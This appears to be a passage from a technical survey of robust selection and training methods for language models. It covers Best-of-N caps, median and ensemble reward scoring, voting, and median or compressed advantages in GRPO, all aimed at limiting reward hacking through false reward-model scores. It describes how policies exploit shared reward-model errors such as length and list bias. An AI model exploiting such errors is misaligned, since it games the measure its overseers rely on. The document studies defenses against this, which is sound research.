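$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

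The first term is the loss from a cap too tight for the selection rule to imitate π*, and the second is the loss from reward hacking. If π* returns only the best 1% of drafts, the first term is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero at M = 100. With an error rate of 0.1%, the second term is 0.1 at M = 100. Drawing more candidates shrinks the third term but does not change the other two.

Sriraman and Block describe the rule's performance as monotone in N, but only its guarantee is monotone. With M = 4 and perfect scores, the win rate falls from 80% with four candidates to 75% with five, because with five the program picks from the top two. A developer can avoid these dips by making N a multiple of M.

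### Is tuned Best-of-N already good enough?

The same paper contains an argument against using caps. The bound for plain Best-of-N is nearly the same, with N in place of M and an added logarithmic factor. With the right N, Best-of-N therefore has almost the same guarantee as the capped rule, and Sriraman and Block prove that no procedure can improve on it by more than a constant and this logarithmic factor. They expect Best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever developers can tune N, since the capped rule also needs tuning.

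They favor the win rate because reward models learn from comparisons. Nobody observes a true numerical quality for an essay or a piece of advice, only which of two answers a person or judge prefers. For questions with right and wrong answers, the choice of measure hardly matters, because a rule with a higher win rate is also right more often.

The paper reports no experiments, and its definition of optimal ignores constant factors that can matter in practice. Suppose again that honest drafts' scores equal their true quality, which follows a bell curve, and that 1% of drafts are overrated answers that outscore all others but lose every real comparison with an honest draft. The table shows the win rate against honest drafts. It also shows the average quality, in standard deviations from the honest drafts' mean, when overrated answers are 3 or 50 standard deviations below that mean. The quantilizers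 have unlimited drafts.

| Rule | Win rate | Average quality, errors at −3 | Average quality, errors at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 10 candidates | 82% | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Best-of-N, 100 candidates | 36% | −1.0 | −31 |
| Random pick from the top 14% | 87% | 1.3 | −2.1 |
| Random pick from the top 58% | 70% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The best settings here are about ten candidates for Best-of-N and about the top 14% for a quantilizer. At these settings, the quantilizer's cap raises the win rate by about five percentage points over Best-of-N, although both rules are optimal under the theory. Picking from the top 14 of 100 drafts already gives a win rate of 86%. But Best-of-N reaches 82% with a tenth as many drafts, so a developer with little computing time might reasonably prefer to tune N.

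The win rate stops being a useful guide in the last column. A dull answer and a disastrous one each lose a single comparison, so replacing disastrous answers with dull ones doesn't raise a rule's win rate. If overrated answers are 50 standard deviations below average, the rule with the best average quality picks from more than half of all drafts and wins only 70% of its comparisons. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that when quality has no limits, a reward model can rank almost every pair of drafts correctly and still leave any selection procedure arbitrarily far behind a better model in average quality. Their result weakens the case for caution when the worst outcome is a disappointing answer, but not when a single bad answer can do lasting harm.

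## Can medians, trimmed means and votes replace trust in one score?

A developer can also make the scores more reliable by collecting several for each candidate and combining them so that one false score cannot control the result. The median over five reward models withstands two false scores of any size. But this protects against false high scores only if the reward models make mistakes independently, and many of their mistakes coincide. Voting among the candidates' answers has a similar weakness, because it selects a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one.

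### Several scores for one answer

A developer can take the median of several scores for each candidate, then run Best-of-N on the medians. The scores for one candidate all estimate the same number, its true quality, and robust statistics handles this kind of problem well. Returning the candidate with the median score, however, would no longer select for high scores.

Suppose five reward models score two answers. The poor answer gets 0.2 from four of them and 10 from the fifth, while the good answer gets 0.8 from all five. The table compares five ways to combine the scores, and its third column shows what happens if one reward model wrongly gives the good answer a 0. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three. The median of means splits the scores into groups (here of two, two and one), averages each group, and takes the median of those averages.

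| Rule | Poor answer, one false 10 | Good answer | Good answer, one false 0 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1/5 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2/5 |
| Median of means | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2/5 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3/5 |

The mean picks the poor answer, and would have done so with any false score above 3.2. The other four rules pick the good answer. The minimum resists false high scores best, because all five reward models would have to overrate an answer to raise it. But a single false 0 would make the good answer lose to a poor answer that all five models score at 0.2. The breakdown point counts errors in both directions, so the minimum does no better than the mean by that measure.

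If fewer than half of the ratings are wrong, the median always stays within the range of the reliable ones, but it can land at the edge of that range. For example, if three reliable ratings are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and two wrong ones are both 1, the median of all five is 0.3, while the median of the reliable three is 0.2. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) states that the median of five language models' ratings equals the median of the three reliable ones even if the other two are wrong. That is true in general only if the two err in opposite directions.

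Robust combinations are less precise than the mean when no score is false. If the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the median of five scores is only as precise as the mean of about 3.5. The trimmed mean of five is as precise as the mean of about 4.4, and the minimum as the mean of about 2.2. The median of means is meant for larger collections, where averaging within groups reduces ordinary noise. However, with 15 scores in five groups of three, three false scores in different groups can control the result, while the plain median withstands seven.

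### Penalties for disagreement

An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), noted that the mean lets a model in training exploit a single faulty reward model. It tested two more cautious rules: taking the minimum score, and subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. Under the second rule, with a multiplier of 0.1, the poor answer in the example gets 0.62 and loses. The variance grows with the square of the error, so this rule is redescending, meaning that a very extreme false score lowers the total. A moderate false score does more damage. If it were 6.45 instead of 10, the poor answer would get 0.825 and win.

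Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score instead in *Helping or Herding?*. This penalizes all disagreement between reward models, so with five scores, one false high score always lowers the result, even for a good answer. For example, an answer that gets 0.8 from four reward models and 10 from the fifth ends up at −1.04 and loses to one that gets 0.2 from all five.

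Medians and minimums also need the reward models to share a zero point, which training on comparisons leaves arbitrary. If three reward models add 0, 10 and 20 to their scores for every answer to a question, the median is always the second one's score and the minimum always the first one's, so the other two don't affect the result. Ranking by the mean is unaffected, because the constants raise every answer's mean equally. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

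### What combining reward models has achieved

The same study remains one of the most thorough comparisons of these rules. The researchers trained five language models from scratch in each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. This let them compare groups of five reward models that shared their early training (pretraining) with groups that did not. The table shows results for the largest size, three billion parameters. The win rate is how often a still larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original language model. Each summary was chosen from 64 candidates and each helpful answer from 32.

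| | Summaries, separate pretraining | Summaries, shared pretraining | Helpful answers, separate pretraining | Helpful answers, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Every way of combining reward models did better than a single model, which reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on helpful answers. For summaries, separate pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule. The mean gave a higher average score than the median in all 12 combinations of task, size and type of group, as one would expect if most errors were ordinary noise and outliers were rare. But the evaluator had learned from the same human comparisons, so it may have missed mistakes that all the reward models shared.

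A newer test found even smaller differences between rules for combining scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The language model was weak, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. Choosing by the mean score selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum and two other rules each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. They did not test the median. Using all five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average.

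Robust rules do better when someone corrupts individual scores. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) studies networks where outside evaluators rate answers, and found that medians and trimmed means tracked the reference ratings more closely than the mean did. Learning which evaluators to trust worked less well because the program judged each evaluator by its distance from a consensus it had helped to form. A dishonest evaluator could therefore keep its influence by staying close to the others.

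The breakdown point also assumes a known number of false scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) instead considers three judges whose scores are each wrong with some probability. If that probability is 10% and the errors are independent, at least two of the three scores are wrong 2.8% of the time, which leaves the median unprotected. At 30%, this happens 22% of the time. Best-of-N searches many candidates, so it may well find one that most of the judges have scored wrongly.

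### Why shared mistakes weaken the guarantee

The breakdown point depends on how many scores are false, even if they share a cause. If one misleading feature makes three of five reward models overrate a draft, an adversary can control the median with that feature alone. The table shows the effect when Best-of-N draws 1,000 candidates. In the first column, each reward model independently overrates 1% of drafts. In the second, all five also overrate the same additional 0.1% of drafts. The calculation assumes that false scores are high enough to win whenever the rule fails to exclude them.

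| Chance of returning an overrated answer | Independent errors only | With 0.1% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of five | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 62% | 86% |
| Median of means | 54% | 83% |
| Median | 1% | 64% |
| Minimum | 1 in 10 million | 63% |

When errors are independent, taking the median or minimum score almost eliminates the problem. Shared errors bring most of it back even when they are ten times rarer, and even taking the minimum doesn't help against them.

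Such errors are likely when reward models share training data, because models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same shortcuts, such as scoring long answers higher. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this when they trained language models on the combined scores. Lists appeared in about 8% of the helpful answers that people had rated, but in roughly half of the answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and lost numbers and detail when it rewarded factual accuracy. Every reward model gave higher scores for these changes, so combining the scores could not prevent them. The researchers suggest that the reward models all make similar errors on answers far from their training data.

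Ensembles that need less computation may share even more errors. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the reward models share one large network, each adds only a small final layer, and the program takes the lowest score. Hong and colleagues traced extreme scores to the hidden state that such a network produces, so one unusual hidden state could distort every model's score at once.

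For a group of K scores with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the mean is only as precise as the mean of this many independent scores:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

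The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second collection of sentences, the vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual vote and a vote among independent judges. Using models from different developers did not remove the correlation between judges either, since the three most similar pairs each combined models from two companies. These were classification tasks, so the correlation may differ when judges rate essays or code.

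A vote can also let weak judges overrule strong ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the five judges described earlier accepted between 6% and 81% of the empty answers. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of the five would accept an empty answer 17% of the time, more often than any of the three best judges alone. For scores of 0 or 1, a majority vote is the same as the median.

Agreement among reward models does not reveal errors they share. If five reward models all give an answer a score of 5, its true quality could be 5, or it could be 2 with all five overrating it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that scores alone cannot reveal such an error without further assumptions. A developer needs an outside check, such as a program that verifies answers or ratings from people. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a combination of n reward models approaches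 the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, but only if they have no shared bias.

One response is to model the features that mislead several judges at once, as *CARE* (2026) does, testing its method on answers with added emojis or fake citations. The method requires assumptions about how the shared errors behave. In Afrin and Shihab's test, it found a correct answer for 9.2% of the problems, no better than the mean.

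*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested when a median protects a robot from corrupted predictions and when it fails. The robot's control program repeatedly predicts its next movements, so seven or eight predictions usually cover each moment, and the standard method averages them. Jiang used the median instead and corrupted some of the camera images behind the predictions. In 53,704 time steps with fewer than half of the predictions corrupted, the median always stayed within the range of the clean ones, as the theory requires, while the mean left it 81% to 93% of the time. When exactly half were corrupted, the median left the range at least 71% of the time. In one simulated task, the median raised the success rate from 34% to 68%. But when a misleading patch in the scene affected nearly all the predictions alike, both methods succeeded only 19% of the time.

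### Votes among the candidates

When questions have short final answers, a developer can also use the agreement among the candidates. The simplest method ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, combine such a vote with a reward model. The program works as follows:

1. It generates N candidates, scores them, and extracts each one's final answer.
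2. It draws m candidates at random from this set, allowing repeats, and notes the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. It repeats the second step many times and returns the final answer that won most often.

Drawing repeatedly from the same sample is called bootstrapping. With m = 1, the procedure is a plain vote, and as m grows it approaches Best-of-N. The researchers recommend setting m to the square root of N or choosing it automatically by looking for a value at which the results are stable.

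The program does not need to run the repetitions, because a formula gives the result. If k is a candidate's position from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N), it wins this share of the draws:

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

A candidate with a false score above all the others therefore wins a share of 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m of the draws, however extreme its score. With 128 candidates and m = 11, that is 8.3%. With m = 128, it would be 63%, and the false score would decide the outcome as it does under Best-of-N. The bound on influence therefore depends on keeping m small. For m = 11, it takes eight of the 128 candidates, all with top scores and the same wrong final answer, to win more than half of the draws. Fewer can be enough if the other candidates' answers are scattered.

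The method beat Best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of five question sets, three language models and two reward models. The table shows four of them, with 128 candidates and ArmoRM as the reward model.

| | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Chemistry, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% | 57.4% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
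| Common sense, Qwen2.5 3B | 80.2% | 76.2% | 79.4% |

On the MATH problems, most of the gain over Best-of-N came from voting itself, since even a plain vote did much better. On the chemistry questions, votes and scores worked well only in combination. The last two rows show small losses where Best-of-N was already accurate. Another method, which adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer, equaled Majority-of-the-Bests in the first row. With a newer reward model, it did better on some question sets. But it is not robust, because one huge score can decide which answer has the largest sum.

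Voting makes the most likely outcome nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. Rakhsha and colleagues illustrate this with a true-or-false question where correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, plus random noise. At one noise level, with unlimited candidates, Best-of-N is right 54% of the time if 30% of the candidates are correct, and Majority-of-the-Bests is then always right. If only 20% are correct, Best-of-N is right 40% of the time, and Majority-of-the-Bests is always wrong. Majority-of-the-Bests can therefore fail every time when the reward model only partly corrects a common mistake.

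Limiting the influence of false high scores also limits the influence of rare correct answers. If only one of 128 candidates solves a hard problem and a good reward model ranks it first, Best-of-N returns it. Under Majority-of-the-Bests, that candidate wins 8.3% of the draws, the same share that a wrong answer ranked first would win. In the experiments, drawing fewer than N candidates at a time did the most harm when the reward model was accurate but the language model was rarely correct.

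### Favoring answers that resemble the others

Essays and advice have no short final answer to count, and two good responses rarely use the same words. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, replace the vote with a measure of similarity. Their rule returns the candidate y with the highest value of

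$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} U(y, y_i)$$

Here U is the similarity between two answers, and β sets how much it counts. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), and U is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. With β = 0, the rule is Best-of-N. With a very large β, the scores no longer affect the choice, and the rule returns the candidate most similar to the rest. This method is called minimum Bayes risk decoding, and the candidate it returns, the medoid, is a kind of median for texts.

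The second term keeps the choice close to what the reference model usually writes. Jinnai and colleagues found similarity more useful for this than the KL divergence, which treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated answers. Estimates of the divergence also varied widely, for example from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers to one question.

The rule does not bound the influence of a false high score. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the similarity term can differ by at most 2β between two candidates, and a candidate whose score leads by more than that always wins. Suppose ordinary answers have an average similarity of 0.8 and an unusual answer has 0.3. With β = 0.5, the unusual answer needs a lead of 0.25 points to win, and with β = 20 it needs 10 points. Clipping the scores or replacing them with ranks first would limit the lead.

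In the experiments, two language models each generated up to 128 answers per prompt. Three rather weak reward models were used, one at a time, to select an answer, and a stronger one served as a proxy for true quality. The rule generally did better than both Best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding. Jinnai and colleagues chose β for each reward model and task on separate prompts, using the stronger reward model. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 20. For one reward model, 20 was best on all three tasks. It was also the largest value they tried, so stronger regularization might have worked even better there.

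Similarity is also a weaker signal than a shared final answer, because two replies that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug can have almost identical embeddings. If most drafts are bland or repeat a popular misconception, the similarity term favors them over a correct or original draft. The rule therefore works best when typical drafts are acceptable and the reward model is unreliable.

### A median over people

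The people whose comparisons train the reward model can also cause false scores. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who misreport their preferences to steer the result. Each labeler's true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and the goal is to maximize the average reward over all labelers. The researchers prove that under an existing method, one labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

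A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the classic theorem that any strategyproof voting method must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the behavior with the best guaranteed result within those margins. The method requires that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Under further restrictions, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

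$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\, k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when the comparisons say little about the best behavior. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. Keeping the second term constant with twice as many labelers takes four times as many comparisons from each.

The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and a third gives it −10. The median is 1, so the model would add as much of the feature as it can. The mean is about −2.7, so the model would avoid it. The median is the better guide if the third labeler is exaggerating, but if the feature really harms that person ten times as much as it benefits each of the others, following the median makes the group worse off on average.

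## How does one false score change a training step?

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on scores, automatically limits how much one false score can affect the model. With 16 answers to a prompt, no answer's advantage can exceed 3.87. But an extreme score also removes almost all the differences between the advantages of the other 15 answers, so the model learns little about which of them were better. Compressing the scores before computing the advantages prevents this if the compression fits the usual spread of the scores, but replacing the mean with a median does not.

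### From scores to advantages

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024. The model writes G answers to a prompt, often between 4 and 16, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation s:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, s is 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The advantages always add up to zero and their squares add up to G, so one answer can have more influence on the training step only if the others have less.

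### One score that keeps growing

Suppose that one answer has a false score D points above the average of the others, and that the other scores have a variance of v. The false score raises the group mean by D/G. It also raises the variance:

$$s^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\,v + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,D^2$$

The false answer lies D(G − 1)/G above the group mean. When D is large, the first term hardly matters and s is close to D√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other cancels D:

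$$A_{\text{false}} \to \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{honest}} \to -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) proves this limit and shows that no advantage in any group can exceed √(G − 1). The gap between the advantages of two honest answers is the difference between their scores divided by s, so it shrinks toward zero as s grows without limit.

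The table shows a group of 16 in which the 15 honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| False score | Its advantage | Honest answer scoring 1 | Honest answer scoring −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.03 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 0.67 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.14 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 3.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

Raising a false score from 100 to 1,000 gains the false answer nothing, so its influence is bounded. But with a false score of 100, the two honest answers are only 0.08 apart, compared with 2.07 when that score is 0. Training also discourages both honest answers, because the false score raises the group mean above 1. A single false score can do this in a group of any size.

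Larger groups raise the limit on the false answer's advantage, from 1.7 with four answers to 3.9 with 16 and 7.9 with 64. But training averages over the group, so the false answer's contribution to the average falls from 0.43 to 0.24 and then 0.12.

### When a tiny lead is enough

GRPO measures an answer's lead relative to the spread of scores in its group. If the other 15 answers tie at 0, a false score of 0.001 gets the full advantage of 3.87, much as Best-of-N picks the top-scoring answer however small its lead.

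Ties are normal when a program or judge only marks answers right or wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer then has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of wrong answers}}{\text{number of correct answers}}}$$

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and the judge accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87. Without the mistake, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. If eight answers are correct and the judge wrongly accepts a ninth, that answer's advantage is only 0.88. A judge's mistakes therefore have the most influence on questions the model cannot yet solve.

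A limit on the size of a reward does not prevent this. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines an extra reward term that developers multiply by a small factor. When the main scores in a group hardly differ, dividing by s cancels the factor, so the extra term controls the advantages even if developers make the factor smaller.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this helps when scores are finely graded and noisy, as a reward model's usually are, because the division magnifies small random differences. It made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong checks. Without the division, a false score no longer shrinks the differences between the honest answers' advantages, but if it is D points above the rest, its own advantage is 15D/16, which has no upper limit.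 Many training programs also cap the size of the whole update. A huge advantage then accounts for most of the capped update, and the honest answers again have little effect.

### A median baseline

The mean of a few scores is a poor baseline even when none of them is false. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that it falls below the true average in about half of all groups, which makes every advantage in those groups too high. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) focuses on cases where the error reverses an advantage's sign, so that training discourages a good answer or encourages a bad one.

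Suppose most of a model's answers to a question score 0, but in a group of two, one scores 1.5 and the other 2. The group's mean is 1.75, so training discourages the answer that scored 1.5, even though it is far better than the model's usual answer. This reversal can happen only when there are at least three different scores. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the mean always lies between the two scores, so training cannot discourage a right answer or encourage a wrong one.

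MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median b, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from b:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - b}{\text{MAD} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The model writes one extra answer so that the group has an odd number, and the program drops the median answer, whose advantage is zero. In the example, if the third answer scores 0, the answer that scores 1.5 is the median, and training does not use it.

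To count reversals, Kim generated 128 answers to each of 250 prompts and treated the signs computed from all 128 as correct. He then drew random groups of two, four and eight answers. In all three combinations of model and task, the signs were wrong most often in groups of two and four, and less often with a median than with a mean. In a separate experiment, he deliberately reversed a share of the signs while training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, and reversing 5% of the signs lowered it by about four percentage points.

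The table shows the model's accuracy on GSM8K after ordinary training. In the middle column, the model also wrote an extra answer, but the program kept the mean as the baseline and dropped the answer with the smallest advantage.

| Answers used per question | GRPO | GRPO with an extra answer | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

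The extra answer alone accounts for little of the gain. Training with two answers per question took about 16% longer than with GRPO, but far less time than training with eight. The gain with two answers ranged from 1.4 to 4.6 points across five combinations of model and task.

Some details weaken the evidence. Kim gives no margins of error, and his tables are inconsistent about whether the best run drew three or four answers per question, so the comparison with an extra answer may not be exact. He also reports gains with a second reward for correct formatting, but he labels those numbers as placeholders in the table's caption.

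Errors in the reward model can reverse signs too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures how far the reward model's weights would have to change before an advantage switched sign. For a score that is the product of a weight vector w and an answer's hidden state h, and without the division by s, this distance is

$$\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

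Hong and colleagues found unusually large hidden states behind extreme scores. These states increase both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so an extreme score does not count as reliable merely because it is extreme.

### Why a robust center is not enough

Li and colleagues prove that a median baseline cannot solve the outlier problem, even though a median stays in place until about half of the scores are false. Suppose that one score grows while the center m stays fixed, and that the program divides every score's distance from m by the same scale d. If d also stays fixed, the false answer's advantage grows without limit. If d grows fast enough to limit that advantage, the differences among the honest answers' advantages shrink to zero. No choice of d avoids both problems, because the same d divides every distance.

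MC-GRPO uses a robust center (the median) and a robust scale (the MAD), so the false answer's advantage has no limit. With scores of 0, 0.1 and 10, the median and the MAD are both 0.1. Ignoring ε, the advantages are −1, 0 and 99, whereas GRPO would give the top answer 1.4. Larger groups do not remove the problem. With 16 honest scores from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the MAD is about 0.67, so a false score of 10 gets an advantage of about 15 and a false score of 1,000 gets about 1,500. MC-GRPO does preserve the differences between the honest answers.

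Kim's experiments could not reveal this weakness, because the scores came from programs that check answers and award at most a few points. The gains from median centering come from a steadier baseline in small groups. Kim acknowledges that it may work less well with learned reward models, whose scores are noisier.

### When the deviation is zero

Right-or-wrong scores cause a different problem for MC-GRPO. In a group with an odd number of scores, one of the two values always has a majority, so the median equals that value. More than half of the distances from the median are then zero, which makes the MAD zero and leaves only ε in the denominator. Kim gives no value for ε, but if it were 0.0001, a lone correct answer worth 2 points would have an advantage of 20,000.

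The optimizer in these experiments, AdamW, scales its steps to the recent size of the updates, which may be why such large advantages did not ruin the training. But it cannot correct an imbalance between groups in the same batch. With partial credit, a group that scores 0, 1.5 and 2 has a MAD of 0.5, so its advantages would be thousands of times smaller than those of a group with a MAD of zero.

With a median baseline, answers with the majority score get an advantage of exactly zero. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, analyze this baseline without the division and find that the model learns only from successes on hard questions and only from failures on easy ones. If a judge accepts one of 17 wrong answers, the model learns only from that false success. Under GRPO, it would also learn slightly to avoid the other 16.

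Such one-sided learning causes problems even when the scores are right. In experiments with other rules, Decugis and colleagues found that giving successes more weight than failures made the model's word choices much less varied, while giving failures more weight made them more random. They recommend starting with equal weight on the two.

### Compressing the distances

Li and colleagues avoid the dilemma by changing the distances. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO. It has one part that handles probability ratios and another that handles rewards in three steps.

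The program first estimates a robust center θ. It divides the scores into blocks and finds a center for each block, where a score's pull on the center levels off at large distances, as in Huber's method. It then combines the block centers with a refined version of the median. On clean data, an ordinary median in this step would have about 1.57 times the variance of a mean, and the refined version has about 1.07 times.

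Next, the program compresses each score's distance u from the center:

$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}$$

Small distances stay nearly the same, and no transformed distance can exceed κ. With κ = 1, a distance of 0.1 stays about 0.1, a distance of 1 becomes 0.71, and distances of 10 and 1,000 both become nearly 1.

The last step divides each compressed distance by the typical size of all of them:

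$$A_i = \frac{\chi(r_i - \theta)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_j \chi(r_j - \theta)^2}}$$

The constant s_min keeps the scale above zero. No compressed distance exceeds κ, so a single false score can raise the scale by only a limited amount, and some of the differences between the honest answers remain.

To test this, Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers by Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters. They raised or lowered one reward model score at a time by up to 16 standard deviations. The table shows the results for the largest error. The middle column is for the version with the robust center but uncompressed distances.

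| | GRPO | Robust center only | Compressed distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the center, in standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Growth of the scale | 27-fold | 28-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Share of honest differences kept | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.520 |

The robust center hardly moved, but using it alone preserved no more of the differences between the correct scores than using the mean did. Compression preserved about half of those differences.

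Error sizes here use the standard deviation of all saved scores, 1.165. Scores within a typical group had a standard deviation of only 0.165, so an error of 16 standard deviations was about 113 times the usual spread within a group. With an error a quarter as large, GRPO kept 14.5% of the honest differences and compression kept 53%.

These measurements cover only the honest answers. According to the formula, compression has much less effect on the false one. With κ = 1 and a spread of 0.165, a false answer at the maximum distance has an advantage of about 3.4, compared with 3.9 under GRPO. The model would still learn the false answer almost as strongly, but it would also learn something from the other 15.

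### Training with RoVR-GSPO

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with rewards from either a program that checks answers or a reward model. They tested each model on five problem sets and averaged three runs for each result. RoVR-GSPO did better than GSPO in all 20 comparisons. Its average gain for Qwen was 2.1 percentage points with the checker and 4.0 with the reward model, and for OLMo the gains were 1.3 and 2.0 points.

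Most of this gain did not come from the protection against false scores. When the researchers trained Qwen with each half of the method separately, the reward side alone added 1.0 point on average and the ratio side alone added 2.2. The reward side's gain was also uneven:

| Problem collection | GSPO | Reward side alone |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Minerva Math | 15.8% | 15.2% |
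| AIME 2025 | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 56.7% | 56.7% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to one more solved problem per run. The researchers also did not add false scores during training. The experiments therefore show that compressed distances do no obvious harm with ordinary scores, but not that they prevent reward hacking.

### Passing scores through a sigmoid

A developer can also compress the scores before the training algorithm sees them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of an answer by the reference model and pass the difference through the sigmoid function:

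$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Preference as Reward (PAR) rewards the model with the probability, as estimated by the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. If the new answer's score leads the reference answer's by 0, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Increasing the lead from 5 to 500 adds less than 0.01, so the model gains almost nothing from more extreme scores.

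They mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the score. The advantage depends on how far the outcome exceeds that prediction. Extreme scores make prediction harder, and the critic's errors carry over into the advantages.

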